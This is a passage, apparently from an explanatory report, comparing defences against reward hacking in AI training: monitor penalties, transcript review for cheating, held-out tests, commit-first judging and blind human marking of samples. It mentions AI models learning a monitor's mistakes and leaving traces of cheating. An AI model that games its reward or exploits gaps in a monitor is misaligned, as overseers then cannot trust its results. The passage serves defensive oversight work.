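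| Penalties from a monitor | The model can't easily learn the monitor's mistakes | A check of every training attempt, about 100,000 per run in the programming experiment by Wong and colleagues |
| Transcript review | Cheating leaves a recognisable trace | Several AI reviews per transcript, plus human checks of flagged and unflagged ones |

For code and mathematics, an operator can often use tests or exact answers for the reward and hold some back for auditing. Commit-first judging is the best substitute when answers are missing but the judge is demonstrably good at the task. Neither method is available for an essay or paper as a whole, and the judges on a panel can make the same mistakes without the scores showing it. An operator with a small budget for such work should probably spend it first on blind human marking of a random sample, because otherwise there is no way to tell whether the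 other defences are working.
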